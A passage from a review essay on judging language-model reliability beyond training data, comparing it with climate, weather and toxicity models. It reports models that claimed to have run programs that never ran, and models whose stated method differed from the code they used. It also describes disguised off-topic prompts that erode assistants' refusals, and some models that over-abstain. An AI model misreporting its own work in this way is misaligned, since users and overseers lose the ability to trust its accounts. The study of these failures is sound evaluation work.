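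Unanimous answers were still more likely to be right. In Kohli's first test set, the nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. On the remaining items, the majority was right only about 63% of the time. Sending the disputed items to a person would therefore catch most of the errors. But it would be a mistake to treat nine matching votes as near-certain proof, because the models don't err independently.

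### A second model as a check

Tan and colleagues examined questions on which one Qwen model repeated the same error every time, and found that a larger Llama model consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them. This need not contradict Kim and colleagues' result, because the 9.6% is a share of all the Qwen model's repeated errors, including those on questions that the Llama model got right, whereas Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can therefore catch many of the first one's errors by getting more questions right, yet still tend to make the same error when both are wrong.

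Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model without having it write an answer. It reads the first model's answer, and they calculate how improbable it finds the words:

surprise = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the second model gives to each token. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 10. In one example, Llama 3 8B confidently dated the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942, and a Qwen model gave that year a low probability.

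On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The second model did not have to be stronger than the first. But on trivia questions with a supporting passage, Llama's uncertainty about its own answers scored 0.89, while how improbable those answers were under the Qwen model scored only 0.77. Gorbett and Jana tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for current commercial models.

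*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines repeated answers with a comparison between models. If a model's answers resemble one another but differ from those of other model families, the method treats this as a sign of missing knowledge. It would catch a model that keeps making the same guess about a Finn's birthplace, provided the other models guess differently. The paper notes that the other models have probably learned from overlapping text, so the method would miss a myth that all the models learned from the web.

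### Shared text and shared code

The evidence doesn't establish that training on much the same web pages makes language models less independent of one another than climate models are. The studies compare finished models whose training text is mostly secret, so they cannot separate the effect of shared text from the effects of plausible wrong options, errors in the answer keys or similar post-training. A fair comparison would also need a common measure of independence, and there is no agreed way to compare errors in regional rainfall with wrong answers about Colombian law.

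Climate models share well-tested laws of physics, along with formulas and code that may be wrong, whereas language models share text that contains both facts and popular falsehoods. Models trained on the same data can also make the same errors when the data contain no falsehoods. For example, three AI weather models trained on the same records all underestimated record-breaking extremes.

Shared origins are also harder to trace among language models than among climate models. Masson and Knutti's clusters of climate models largely matched known institutions and components. In the Colombian test, Manrique and colleagues found that language models clustered by ability instead, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although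 the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Choosing models from different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that they are independent.

An operator whose experts already check a random sample of answers can use that sample to measure how often the models are wrong when they agree. Unanimous answers about Kohli's first set of sentence pairs were wrong 9% of the time, but GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to graduate science questions were wrong 48% of the time, so no fixed level of agreement makes an answer safe to accept.

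## Tests that check the answer itself

Nine models can agree and still be wrong, because comparing their answers with one another doesn't check them against the real outcome. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses the name "model-land" for an imaginary world in which modellers judge simulations against other simulations. It describes two ways out. Which one a modeller can take depends on how soon and how often the real outcome arrives.

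### Weather-like and climate-like tasks

In a weather-like task, the same system makes many forecasts, and the outcome of each is soon known. A weather model that runs every six hours for five years produces about 7,300 forecasts, enough to work out how far to trust it in each season and at each lead time. Thompson and Smith also class daily forecasts of the oil price as weather-like. The record of forecasts and outcomes also shows where a model stops being useful. Meteorologists could run today's weather models a year ahead, but the results would be less informative than the spread of past temperatures for that time of year.

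In a climate-like task, modellers may make only one forecast, or they may replace the model long before the outcome is known. Thompson and Smith's examples include whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which physicists did calculate, and the hottest day of 2099 in a particular Oxford quadrangle.

The remedy is then expert judgement, stated openly. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took the central 90% range of the climate models' results for global temperature in 2100, and judged that the real temperature had about a one-third chance of falling outside it, rather than 10%. The models could not have supplied this correction, because it allows for things they leave out. Thompson and Smith's own forecasting systems show a "purple light" when a simulation enters a state for which there are no data, or when its output looks abnormal, but the output can look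 normal even when the simulation lacks an important process.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Downscaling Global Climate Model Future Projections*, Benestad (2026) warns against assuming that machine learning's successes with weather will carry over to climate. Downscaling means estimating local rainfall or temperature from the coarse output of a global climate model. A network learns the link between large-scale and local conditions from past records, but a warmer climate may change that link. Benestad compares this to training a model on winter rainfall and using it in summer.

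One influential study trained its network on the years 1980–2005 and tested it on 2006–2014. Benestad expects machine learning to outperform older statistical methods on such tests because it has far more adjustable parameters, but argues that the tests provide no information about reliability in a future climate. That is slightly too strong, since a method that fails in today's climate is unlikely to work in a future one. Passing, however, is only weak evidence that a method will remain reliable. A weather forecast can be checked within days, but it will take decades to learn whether a downscaled projection was realistic.

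In a blog post, *AI/ML climate magic?* (2026), Benestad describes helping to develop the statistical methods that machine learning might displace, and so has a stake in the argument. These methods predict a few properties of the local climate, such as the share of days with rain, instead of each day's weather. They also depend on a link estimated from past data, so the same objection applies, though having fewer parameters may make them more robust.

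Benestad cites work in which networks accurately reproduced simulated future rainfall, including extremes, but only when their training data included simulations of a changed climate. That work compared the networks with another model, however, and regional climate models can disagree even when they receive the same large-scale conditions.

### Answers that are quick to check

Benestad also used the language model Gemini to look for papers that the review had missed. In some cases, Gemini's description of a paper included questions that the paper did not discuss. Anyone can find such an error by opening the paper, whereas a projection of rainfall in 2080 can't be checked against observations until then.

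Much of what people ask of language models can be checked in this way. Users can run a program's tests or look for a quotation in its source. The check is most valuable when it takes much less work than finding the answer and does not rely on the model. If a model states that 8,051 is 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it, whether or not the number 8,051 appeared in the training text.

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Fable by July 2026, is a much grander case. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. An example is

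(x, y) → (x + y², y)

Another polynomial map undoes this one by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point, and for this map it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

Refuting the Jacobian conjecture requires a polynomial map that has a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant but sends two different points to the same place, and so has no inverse. Checking a proposed map takes some differentiation and multiplication, and two substitutions. The counterexample that Terence Tao discusses in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. He notes that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be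 found by brute force.

Proofs usually take longer to check. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. It would be hard to have people check hundreds of results at once this way.

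On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Few people could have read much of the collection by then, so the three withdrawals are a minimum for the number of faulty papers and can't serve as an error rate.

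About 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Lean is a programming language for proofs, in which a small, trusted program checks that every step follows from the ones before. The program would reject a proof that depended on a sign error, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. If someone leaves out a minus sign when translating the problem into Lean, the result may be a valid proof of the wrong statement. A mathematician therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

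These results refute the unqualified claim that language models cannot go beyond their data, of which Kimuya and colleagues' "novelty horizon" is one version. Mathematicians had no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so the training text could not have supplied one. Even if the model found it by recombining familiar algebra, most new mathematics is made that way too.

The weaker claim that models are unreliable on problems this far beyond their data still holds. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Progress on 372 of them is a success rate of about 9%. That rate is excellent when answers are easy to check, because a mathematician can discard the failures with little effort. If the other attempts had produced plausible but wrong proofs and there were no check, a reader would have had to find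 one good answer among about ten.

Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case, because its answers can be checked and developers can therefore reward models for correct ones during post-training. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about how models perform in fields where neither the developer nor the user can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Environmental calculations run as code

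A calculation about air pollution or cloud droplets looks almost as easy to check as a proof, because anyone can run it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on such calculations, using 436 problems from 13 textbooks. For each problem, a model had to write a short program, and a computer ran it. The answer counted as right only if every quantity was within 5% of the reference value.

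Nine models were tested three times each, seven of them with reasoning both on and off. Scores ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Changing the numbers in 346 of the problems did not significantly change any model's score, so the models were mostly not reciting textbook answers. The comparison could have missed an advantage from memorisation of up to about two points.

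Ran and colleagues then took 670 multiple-choice questions from an earlier test, AtmosSci-Bench. Models answered each question twice, once by choosing among four options and once by writing a program without seeing the options. These are the results for the three models that they ran in both formats:

| Model | Chose the right option | Computed the right value | Gap after allowances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
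| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 94.5% | 60.0% | 31 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 49.6% | 21 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 43.3% | 38 points |

The last column makes two allowances. It accepts computed values within 20% of the reference, and it removes the benefit of guessing with the formula

corrected score = (score − 1/4) ÷ (1 − 1/4)

For GPT-5.5, this lowers the figure from 80.1% to 73.5%. Nineteen of the 67 question templates also had faulty answer keys. Excluding those templates reduced the gap across all six models compared from 20 to 39 points to 12 to 27 points.

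The models' responses help explain the gap. Often a model computed a badly wrong value and then picked the nearest option, sometimes after writing that its value was not on the list. A grader who sees only the letter would mark that answer correct.

Other failures did not show in the final answers because they were in the model's account of how it got there. One problem, which only 2 of 48 runs got right, concerns pollution spreading on a totally overcast night and specifies a set of coefficients from Turner. The answer from GPT-5.5 with reasoning cited Turner's coefficients, but its program used Briggs's. Another model classed the air as stable because it was night, although cloud slows the cooling of the ground and makes the air neutral on an overcast night.

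Ran and colleagues also confirmed that ten answers reported results from programs that were never run. Eight came from two ClimateGPT models, which developers had adapted for climate questions, and two came from Qwen-3.6-27B. None came from the strongest models, but the researchers searched only for telltale wording in the answers, so ten is a minimum. They also went back to AtmosSci-Bench and found recorded solutions that described running code when none had run. The original graders had counted these as ordinary calculation errors.

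The part of the study most relevant to extrapolation is a set of 67 traps, each of which changes a single detail of a textbook problem so that the usual method no longer applies. The speed of a falling drop is a simple example, though not one from the study. Stokes' law makes the speed proportional to the square of the diameter. It correctly gives about 1.2 cm per second for a cloud droplet 0.02 mm across. For a raindrop 2 mm across, it gives about 120 metres per second, but real raindrops of that size fall at 6 or 7. The two questions differ by one number, so a detector that compares their wording would find almost no distance between them.

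Each model failed between 3% and 36% of the traps based on problems it had solved, and weaker models generally failed more. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations tested gave the exact wrong answer that Ran and colleagues had predicted. The 3% figure is probably too low for the best models, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the traps and was also one of the models tested, and Ran and colleagues kept a trap only if a frontier model could solve it.

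Agreement between models would not have revealed all of these errors. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of 48 runs gave the same wrong value. On one about water vapour, 21 runs left out the same factor. Ran and colleagues point out that a majority vote would turn such an error into the accepted answer. Their own reference values carry some of this risk, because they relied on agreement between three models when a textbook gave no answer. As a safeguard, an expert rederived the calculation for every problem.

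Running a program therefore checks much less than running a proof through Lean. It guarantees that the arithmetic took place, which is useful for problems that need many repeated steps. For example, finding the diameter of a small particle from its fall speed requires a correction that depends on the diameter itself. Models answering in prose often stopped after one round, while their programs could repeat the calculation until the value settled. But the program for the raindrop would run without an error and print 120 metres per second. Ran and colleagues caught the wrong methods because they had reference answers, which users normally lack. Users can still compare the result with a measured value, or check that the mass of pollutant entering a lake equals the mass that leaves, decays or stays.

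### Search, documents and tools

Code, search results and supplied documents can all support an answer without being in the training text. A network's connection strengths stay fixed during a conversation, but the text in its input grows. If a model's knowledge cutoff is before last week's election, its training text can't support an answer about that election, but a search that finds the official result can. Weather models similarly take in new observations before each run while their equations stay the same.

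A fixed distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to such a system, because a detector based on it would flag the election question both before and after the search. The operator instead has to check whether the input now contains enough to answer the question, as with assistants that answer from a fixed collection.

A model can still answer wrongly when it has search. In Min and colleagues' test, the medium-sized OLMo-2 model with search got fewer than half of the answers on one collection exactly right. A search can miss the relevant page or find one about a different person with the same name. The page may also be wrong, and a model that would have answered correctly from memory may then repeat the mistake.

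An answer can also contradict a sound document. Suppose a water company gives an assistant its latest survey, which lists a reservoir's capacity as 38 million cubic metres because silt has built up. Dozens of older web pages in the training text list 45 million. If the assistant answers 45 million, it has relied on its training instead of the survey. If it answers 38 million but that figure is a misprint, the answer matches the survey and is still wrong. Checking an answer against a document tests only whether the document supports it. That may be enough for the company, but a dam engineer also needs to know whether the survey is right.

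This check is harder for some kinds of statement than for others. Software can search a report for a quoted sentence or a figure. Checking a paraphrase takes judgement, because "the company considered dredging" can easily become "the company plans to dredge". Statements about absence are the hardest to check. To confirm that a report never mentions dredging, someone has to read all of it or trust a search for every word the writers might have used.

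Gemini's misdescribed papers are failures of this kind, and a citation makes them more persuasive because many readers will take it as evidence that somebody has checked. Warning scores based on a model's uncertainty don't help much here either, as Agnimo and colleagues' results on supplied documents showed. The invented program runs are easier to catch, because an operator who keeps a log of the programs that actually ran can compare it with the model's account.

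### Choosing between research proposals

Some answers can't be checked by running anything or consulting a document. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) note in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that many of the tasks people hope AI will do in managing AI risks lack practical feedback from experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such task, deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

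Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% where the first researcher reported strong confidence.

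To get a clearer standard, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

The best language model, Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the others scored between about 41% and the mid-50s or thereabouts, all within the range that chance could produce. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is

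√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) = 0.052

or about 5 points, so even 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. The real uncertainty is larger, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, scores on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question rose by 17 points.

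Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reported a rerun in November in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score reliably below chance would mean that a model consistently preferred the opposite of what the researchers did, but a test of this size can hardly distinguish that from having no idea.

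The quality of the standard is also uncertain. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models' resources were also too limited. More time would not remove every disagreement. In the discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for example about how widely a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. An experiment could settle many of the disagreements about expectations, but few of those about how much each criterion should count.

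As in climate modelling, there is no outcome to check against, so Baig and colleagues use human judgement as the standard. A model that disagrees with the labels could therefore in principle be right. Thompson and Smith's second way out relies on experts to judge how far to trust a model. Climate scientists could draw on physics and a century of observations when they widened the temperature range, but the safety researchers barely agreed with one another until they had talked, and then mainly on the cases where they felt most confident.

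Models do better at research when they get results back from their attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults that public tests can measure, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods reduced them significantly. According to analyses that Hall and Myers (2026) cite in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, AI's judgement about experiments now exceeds a human expert baseline. In their own political science test, the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

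We can check some judgements by treating them as forecasts and waiting for the outcome. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research much better than the concrete approaches. An unmatched proposal may still be a good idea that scientists overlooked, but experts who did not know the source of each idea judged the models' unmatched proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers.

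That check took about a year, and it measured what scientists chose to work on, which may differ from what was worth doing. For some safety research, even waiting a year would not help. Baig and colleagues give the example of forecasting the risks of future AI systems, where a developer has to choose which work to fund before anyone has built those systems.

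## Declared limits and refusals in practice

When nobody can check a model's answer in time, the user has to rely on what the model's builders have disclosed about where it works. Toxicologists have made this disclosure routine, because regulators often have to decide about chemicals that no laboratory has tested.

### Limits as part of the result

Under the OECD's 2004 principles, a toxicity model should have a defined applicability domain if regulators are to consider it. In notes they agreed at the same time, OECD members explained that these models simplify chemistry, so each can make reliable predictions only for some kinds of structure, property and mechanism.

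Regulators later found that a valid model can still produce unacceptable predictions. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds a check on each prediction. The developer describes the model and its domain on one standard form, and the company using the model reports its prediction on another. A regulator then checks that the input was correct, the chemical is within the domain, the prediction is reliable and the result suits the decision at hand. If the chemical is clearly outside the domain, the regulator should normally disregard the prediction, but may make an exception when a laboratory test is technically impossible and someone still needs a number. For a chemical near the boundary, the decision depends on other evidence, such as the model's accuracy on similar chemicals.

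Developers can choose the boundary of a model's domain, and they measure accuracy inside it, so a narrower domain generally gives a better score. Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 test chemicals. If the developer restricts the domain to 50 of those chemicals and the model is right for 47, its accuracy rises from 80% to 94%. Both figures are correct, but neither means much unless the domain is reported with it.

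The framework also warns about predictions of no effect. Some models search a molecule for fragments known to cause harm and predict that it is inactive if they find none. The molecule may still contain a harmful fragment that was missing from the training data, so regulators should check whether the model covers every part of the molecule.

An ecologist can apply the same rule to a map by leaving cells outside the area of applicability blank. In Schumacher and colleagues' test with randomly placed samples, this would have removed a tenth of the map and cut its true error by more than half. A blank cell is harder to ignore than a caveat in the text because it gives the reader no number to misuse. However, the blank cells are often the unsurveyed places where people most want a prediction.

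Climate scientists can seldom decline to make projections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) instead describes its findings on two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, with "very likely" meaning at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. In 2013 the panel rated the climate models' 90% range for future temperature as only "likely".

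The two scales measure different things. We can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. We might also give 50% to a claim about an obscure chemical because we know nothing about it, and one new experiment could change that figure completely. A language model's probability for an answer doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Adequate for a purpose

A model's domain describes the cases it can handle, but users also need to know what they can use its results for. In *Model Evaluation*, Wendy Parker (2020) argues that modellers should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker objects to saying that a good match with observations confirms the model itself. Modellers usually know that some of the model's assumptions are false, and talk of confirming the whole model can lead people to trust other results that those assumptions make unreliable.

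Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if it is very likely to achieve the purpose whenever people use it that way. A chatbot that guesses someone's birthday correctly by luck is adequate only in the first sense.

One of Parker's examples is a model that predicts whether the sea will rise above hazardous levels at points on the US coast in the next 48 hours. To call it adequate, we have to specify who uses it (forecasters at the National Hurricane Center), how they use it, and in what circumstances, including a climate like today's. Parker calls this the context of use. The same model could be inadequate for a city planner deciding where to build in 2080.

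A model that represents the world well can still fail its users. Its equations may be accurate but too complicated for the people who need an explanation. If a language model gives a correct drug dose in micrograms, the answer may be adequate for a pharmacist but dangerous for a parent who reads it as milligrams.

Regulators have begun to apply this idea to AI. The OECD's framework for assessing toxicity models covers those built with any technique, including neural networks, and assessors should repeat the assessment when someone wants to use a model for a new purpose. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support regulatory decisions about drugs. The agency recommends that a company state the question, define the model's context of use, assess the risk, plan and carry out tests, document the results, and decide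 whether the model is adequate for that context.

In the FDA's draft, risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one example, a model picks out trial participants who can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because the model alone decides, and a mistake could kill someone. A model that checks the fill level of drug vials carries less risk if staff also measure a sample from each batch. FDA guidance does not bind companies even when final, and this draft covers specific uses in drug regulation, so it does not require the developer of a general chatbot to declare a domain.

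Weather researchers likewise test AI models on the tasks people will use them for. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR) says good results on withheld data are not enough. Its researchers also check whether a model conserves mass and energy, produces realistic weather patterns, gives reliable estimates of uncertainty and works in unfamiliar conditions.

### A proposed label for every answer

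An aerospace engineer has proposed giving language-model answers similar labels. In aerospace, a model of the forces on a wing might match wind-tunnel tests to within 5% at speeds between Mach 0.7 and 0.85 and over a stated range of angles. Engineers trust it within those bounds and treat anything beyond them as extrapolation.

The proposed label for a language model has three parts. The first is how densely the training text covers the topic. The second is whether that text covers the specific problem, and how close the nearest examples are. The third is whether the answer stays stable when the user rewords the question, or when software switches off random parts of the network. Each part gets a percentage, and the product of the three is the overall confidence, meaning the probability that the answer is correct.

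| Question | Density | Coverage | Stability | Overall confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do these symptoms mean I have Lyme disease? | 95% | 25% | 50% | 12% |
| What is the minimum wire gauge for a 20-amp circuit? | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

The engineer offers the percentages only as illustrations and acknowledges that multiplying the three factors is too simple because they are related. A more serious problem is that the 12% cannot be the probability that the answer is correct. Lyme disease is a yes-or-no question here, so if "yes" had only a 12% chance of being correct, "no" would have an 88% chance, and the user could get a fairly reliable diagnosis by reversing the answer. The 12% is at best a score for how poorly supported the answer is.

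Multiplying the factors also counts the same weakness several times. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the training text contains a certain fact. If it does, the topic is dense, the coverage is close, the answer is stable and the model is right. If it doesn't, none of these holds. The answer is therefore right 50% of the time, but multiplying three factors of 50% gives 12.5%. No answer can score above 86%, even for a question as easy as the capital of France.

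Coverage is also hard to measure, because there is no agreed space for measuring distances between texts. Phrase counts only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. Stability is easier to measure, but a highly stable answer is labelled 95%, while GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to graduate science questions were wrong almost half the time.

The wire example also shows that the labels can miss a detail left out of the question. In the United States the standard answer is 12-gauge copper wire, but aluminium wire has to be thicker. A question that does not mention the metal could get an unsafe answer with three high labels. An aerodynamic model avoids this problem because it does not run until someone enters the speed and the angle.

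A developer could keep the three labels and replace the invented percentages with measured ones. The scheme has three levels of density, four of coverage and three of stability, which makes 36 combinations. Experts could check 100 answers for each combination and report the share that were right. This would take 3,600 checks, and each share would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Correlation between the labels would no longer matter, because nobody would multiply the percentages. But the results would apply only to questions like those checked, and a new version of the model would need new checks.

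### How often language models decline to answer

A simpler way to declare a limit is to say "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions that often have no definite answer. Some questions concern things nobody knows, and others leave out necessary details, rest on a false premise or need up-to-date information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is most intensive.

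*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked a Gemma model about invented places.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which uses questions that do have an answer. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes it as 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. One question asks what year a particular philosopher introduced a particular phrase. In the prompt, the model is invited to admit ignorance and told that this is better than a wrong answer.

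General ability was a poor predictor of reliability on this test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, scored higher on the test's overall index than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which were more capable in general. Two other models with strong general scores did badly on the index because they hallucinated often.

The usual "hallucination rate" in such tests is easy to misread because it is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that a model either got wrong or declined to answer. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, its hallucination rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, although it answered only 10% of the questions wrongly. A model that abstains on every question has a rate of zero, so the figure is useful only alongside the share of right answers.

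Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. By the usual definition, a rate of 4.2% means it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all the questions. A different model, Claude Fable 5.2, had the highest accuracy in November 2026, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

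Some models do abstain often, though. *Jais 3* (2026), the developer's report on six Arabic-centred language models, compares them with other models on short factual questions in Arabic and English. With extended reasoning switched on, the Jais models usually abstained when they could not give the right answer, while two of the three leading commercial models tested almost always guessed.

The result suggests that a model can reason and still abstain. It doesn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, who studied older models and mostly different kinds of question. A model may well learn to abstain when it can't recall a date without learning to notice when a question omits a detail.

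Too much abstention is also a failure. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other things, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama got 30% wrong and declined the remaining 31%, while Gemma got 59% wrong and declined fewer than 3%. Llama is the safer of the two. But GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which would annoy people using them as a reference work. The paper recommends that when a model declines, it should also suggest where the user can find the answer.

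### Assistants with an assigned job

Companies often restrict a general model to a single job by describing its limits in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. These instructions are the closest thing to a declared domain in everyday use of language models. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they work with 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt described what the assistant should answer and what it should refuse.

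They asked each assistant suitable questions and 3,351 factual questions on unrelated subjects. Another language model then rewrote the unrelated questions to look like part of the assistant's job. For instance, someone might hide an algebra problem in a request about appointment times. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of suitable questions accepted and the average share of unrelated questions refused:

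score = 2 × accepted × refused ÷ (accepted + refused)

GPT-5 accepted 99% of the suitable questions and refused 98% of the plain unrelated ones but only 63% of the disguised ones. Its average refusal rate was therefore 81%, and its score was 89. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Plain unrelated questions refused | Disguised unrelated questions refused | Score |
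| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

The best commercial models of 2025 kept to their assigned subjects well, but many open models refused off-topic questions only when they were obviously unrelated. Answering one disguised off-topic question could also make an assistant less likely to refuse later ones. When Llama 3.3 70B was acting as a human-resources assistant, its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69% to 3% after it had answered one.

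Reminding the model, after the user's question, to focus on its system prompt raised Llama's score from 54 to 95. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject 43% of suitable questions, up from 3%. An operator therefore has to test such a fix on ordinary customers' questions as well as on attacks.

These results show how well models keep to the questions they are permitted to answer, not whether their data support the answers. A model acting as a bank assistant may be able to solve an algebra problem that it should refuse. It should refuse because the bank tested it only on banking and so has no evidence about the quality of its other answers. An assistant can also stay on topic and still be wrong. Lei and colleagues mention the Air Canada case to show what is at stake, but that chatbot misinformed a customer about the airline's own bereavement fares, an error that refusing every off-topic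 question would not have prevented.

### Vaguer answers

A long answer can mix well-supported claims with guesses, so withholding the whole answer loses the well-supported claims too. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, instead have the model make its doubtful claims vaguer.

The model writes an answer, splits it into single claims, then states its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes less and less specific versions and states its confidence in those too. Suppose the claim is that Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, and the threshold is 85%. If the model gives 60% to the full date, 75% to July 1897 and 95% to 1897, it keeps only the year in the final answer. If no version reaches the threshold, the model drops the claim.

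To compare this with simply deleting doubtful claims, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of how much information remains. They look up how many people in a large database fit each claim:

information = 1 − ln(people who fit the claim) ÷ ln(all people in the database)

The database lists about 12.4 million people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28, so replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information.

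They tested five models on biographies and on questions from 38 subject areas. For each method, they varied the threshold and plotted the share of false claims against the information kept. A smaller area under this curve is better. Making claims vaguer rather than deleting them reduced the area by an average of 21% on the biographies and 13% on the other questions. A separate program checked the claims by searching Wikipedia, and its results agreed well with a manual check of 500 claims.

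Goren and colleagues also use past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate near a target, much as conformal prediction does.

The method works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. If the model is 95% confident in a popular misconception, the misconception will remain in full detail. Vagueness also doesn't help when the model has no information about the fact. If a villager's birthday is missing from the training text, the month is as much a guess as the day, and the only safe answer is the uninformative one that the villager has a birthday. For some purposes, even a correct vague answer is useless. A voter who learns that registration closes "in October" may still miss the deadline.

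### Chatbots and the 2026 US elections

Questions about how to vote are a hard test of declared limits because, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out, US election procedures differ between states, often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. ISD, a research organisation that studies online manipulation, has also found that people can influence chatbots by publishing material on topics with few authoritative sources. Sparse data therefore makes a model vulnerable to deliberate deception as well as prone to guessing.

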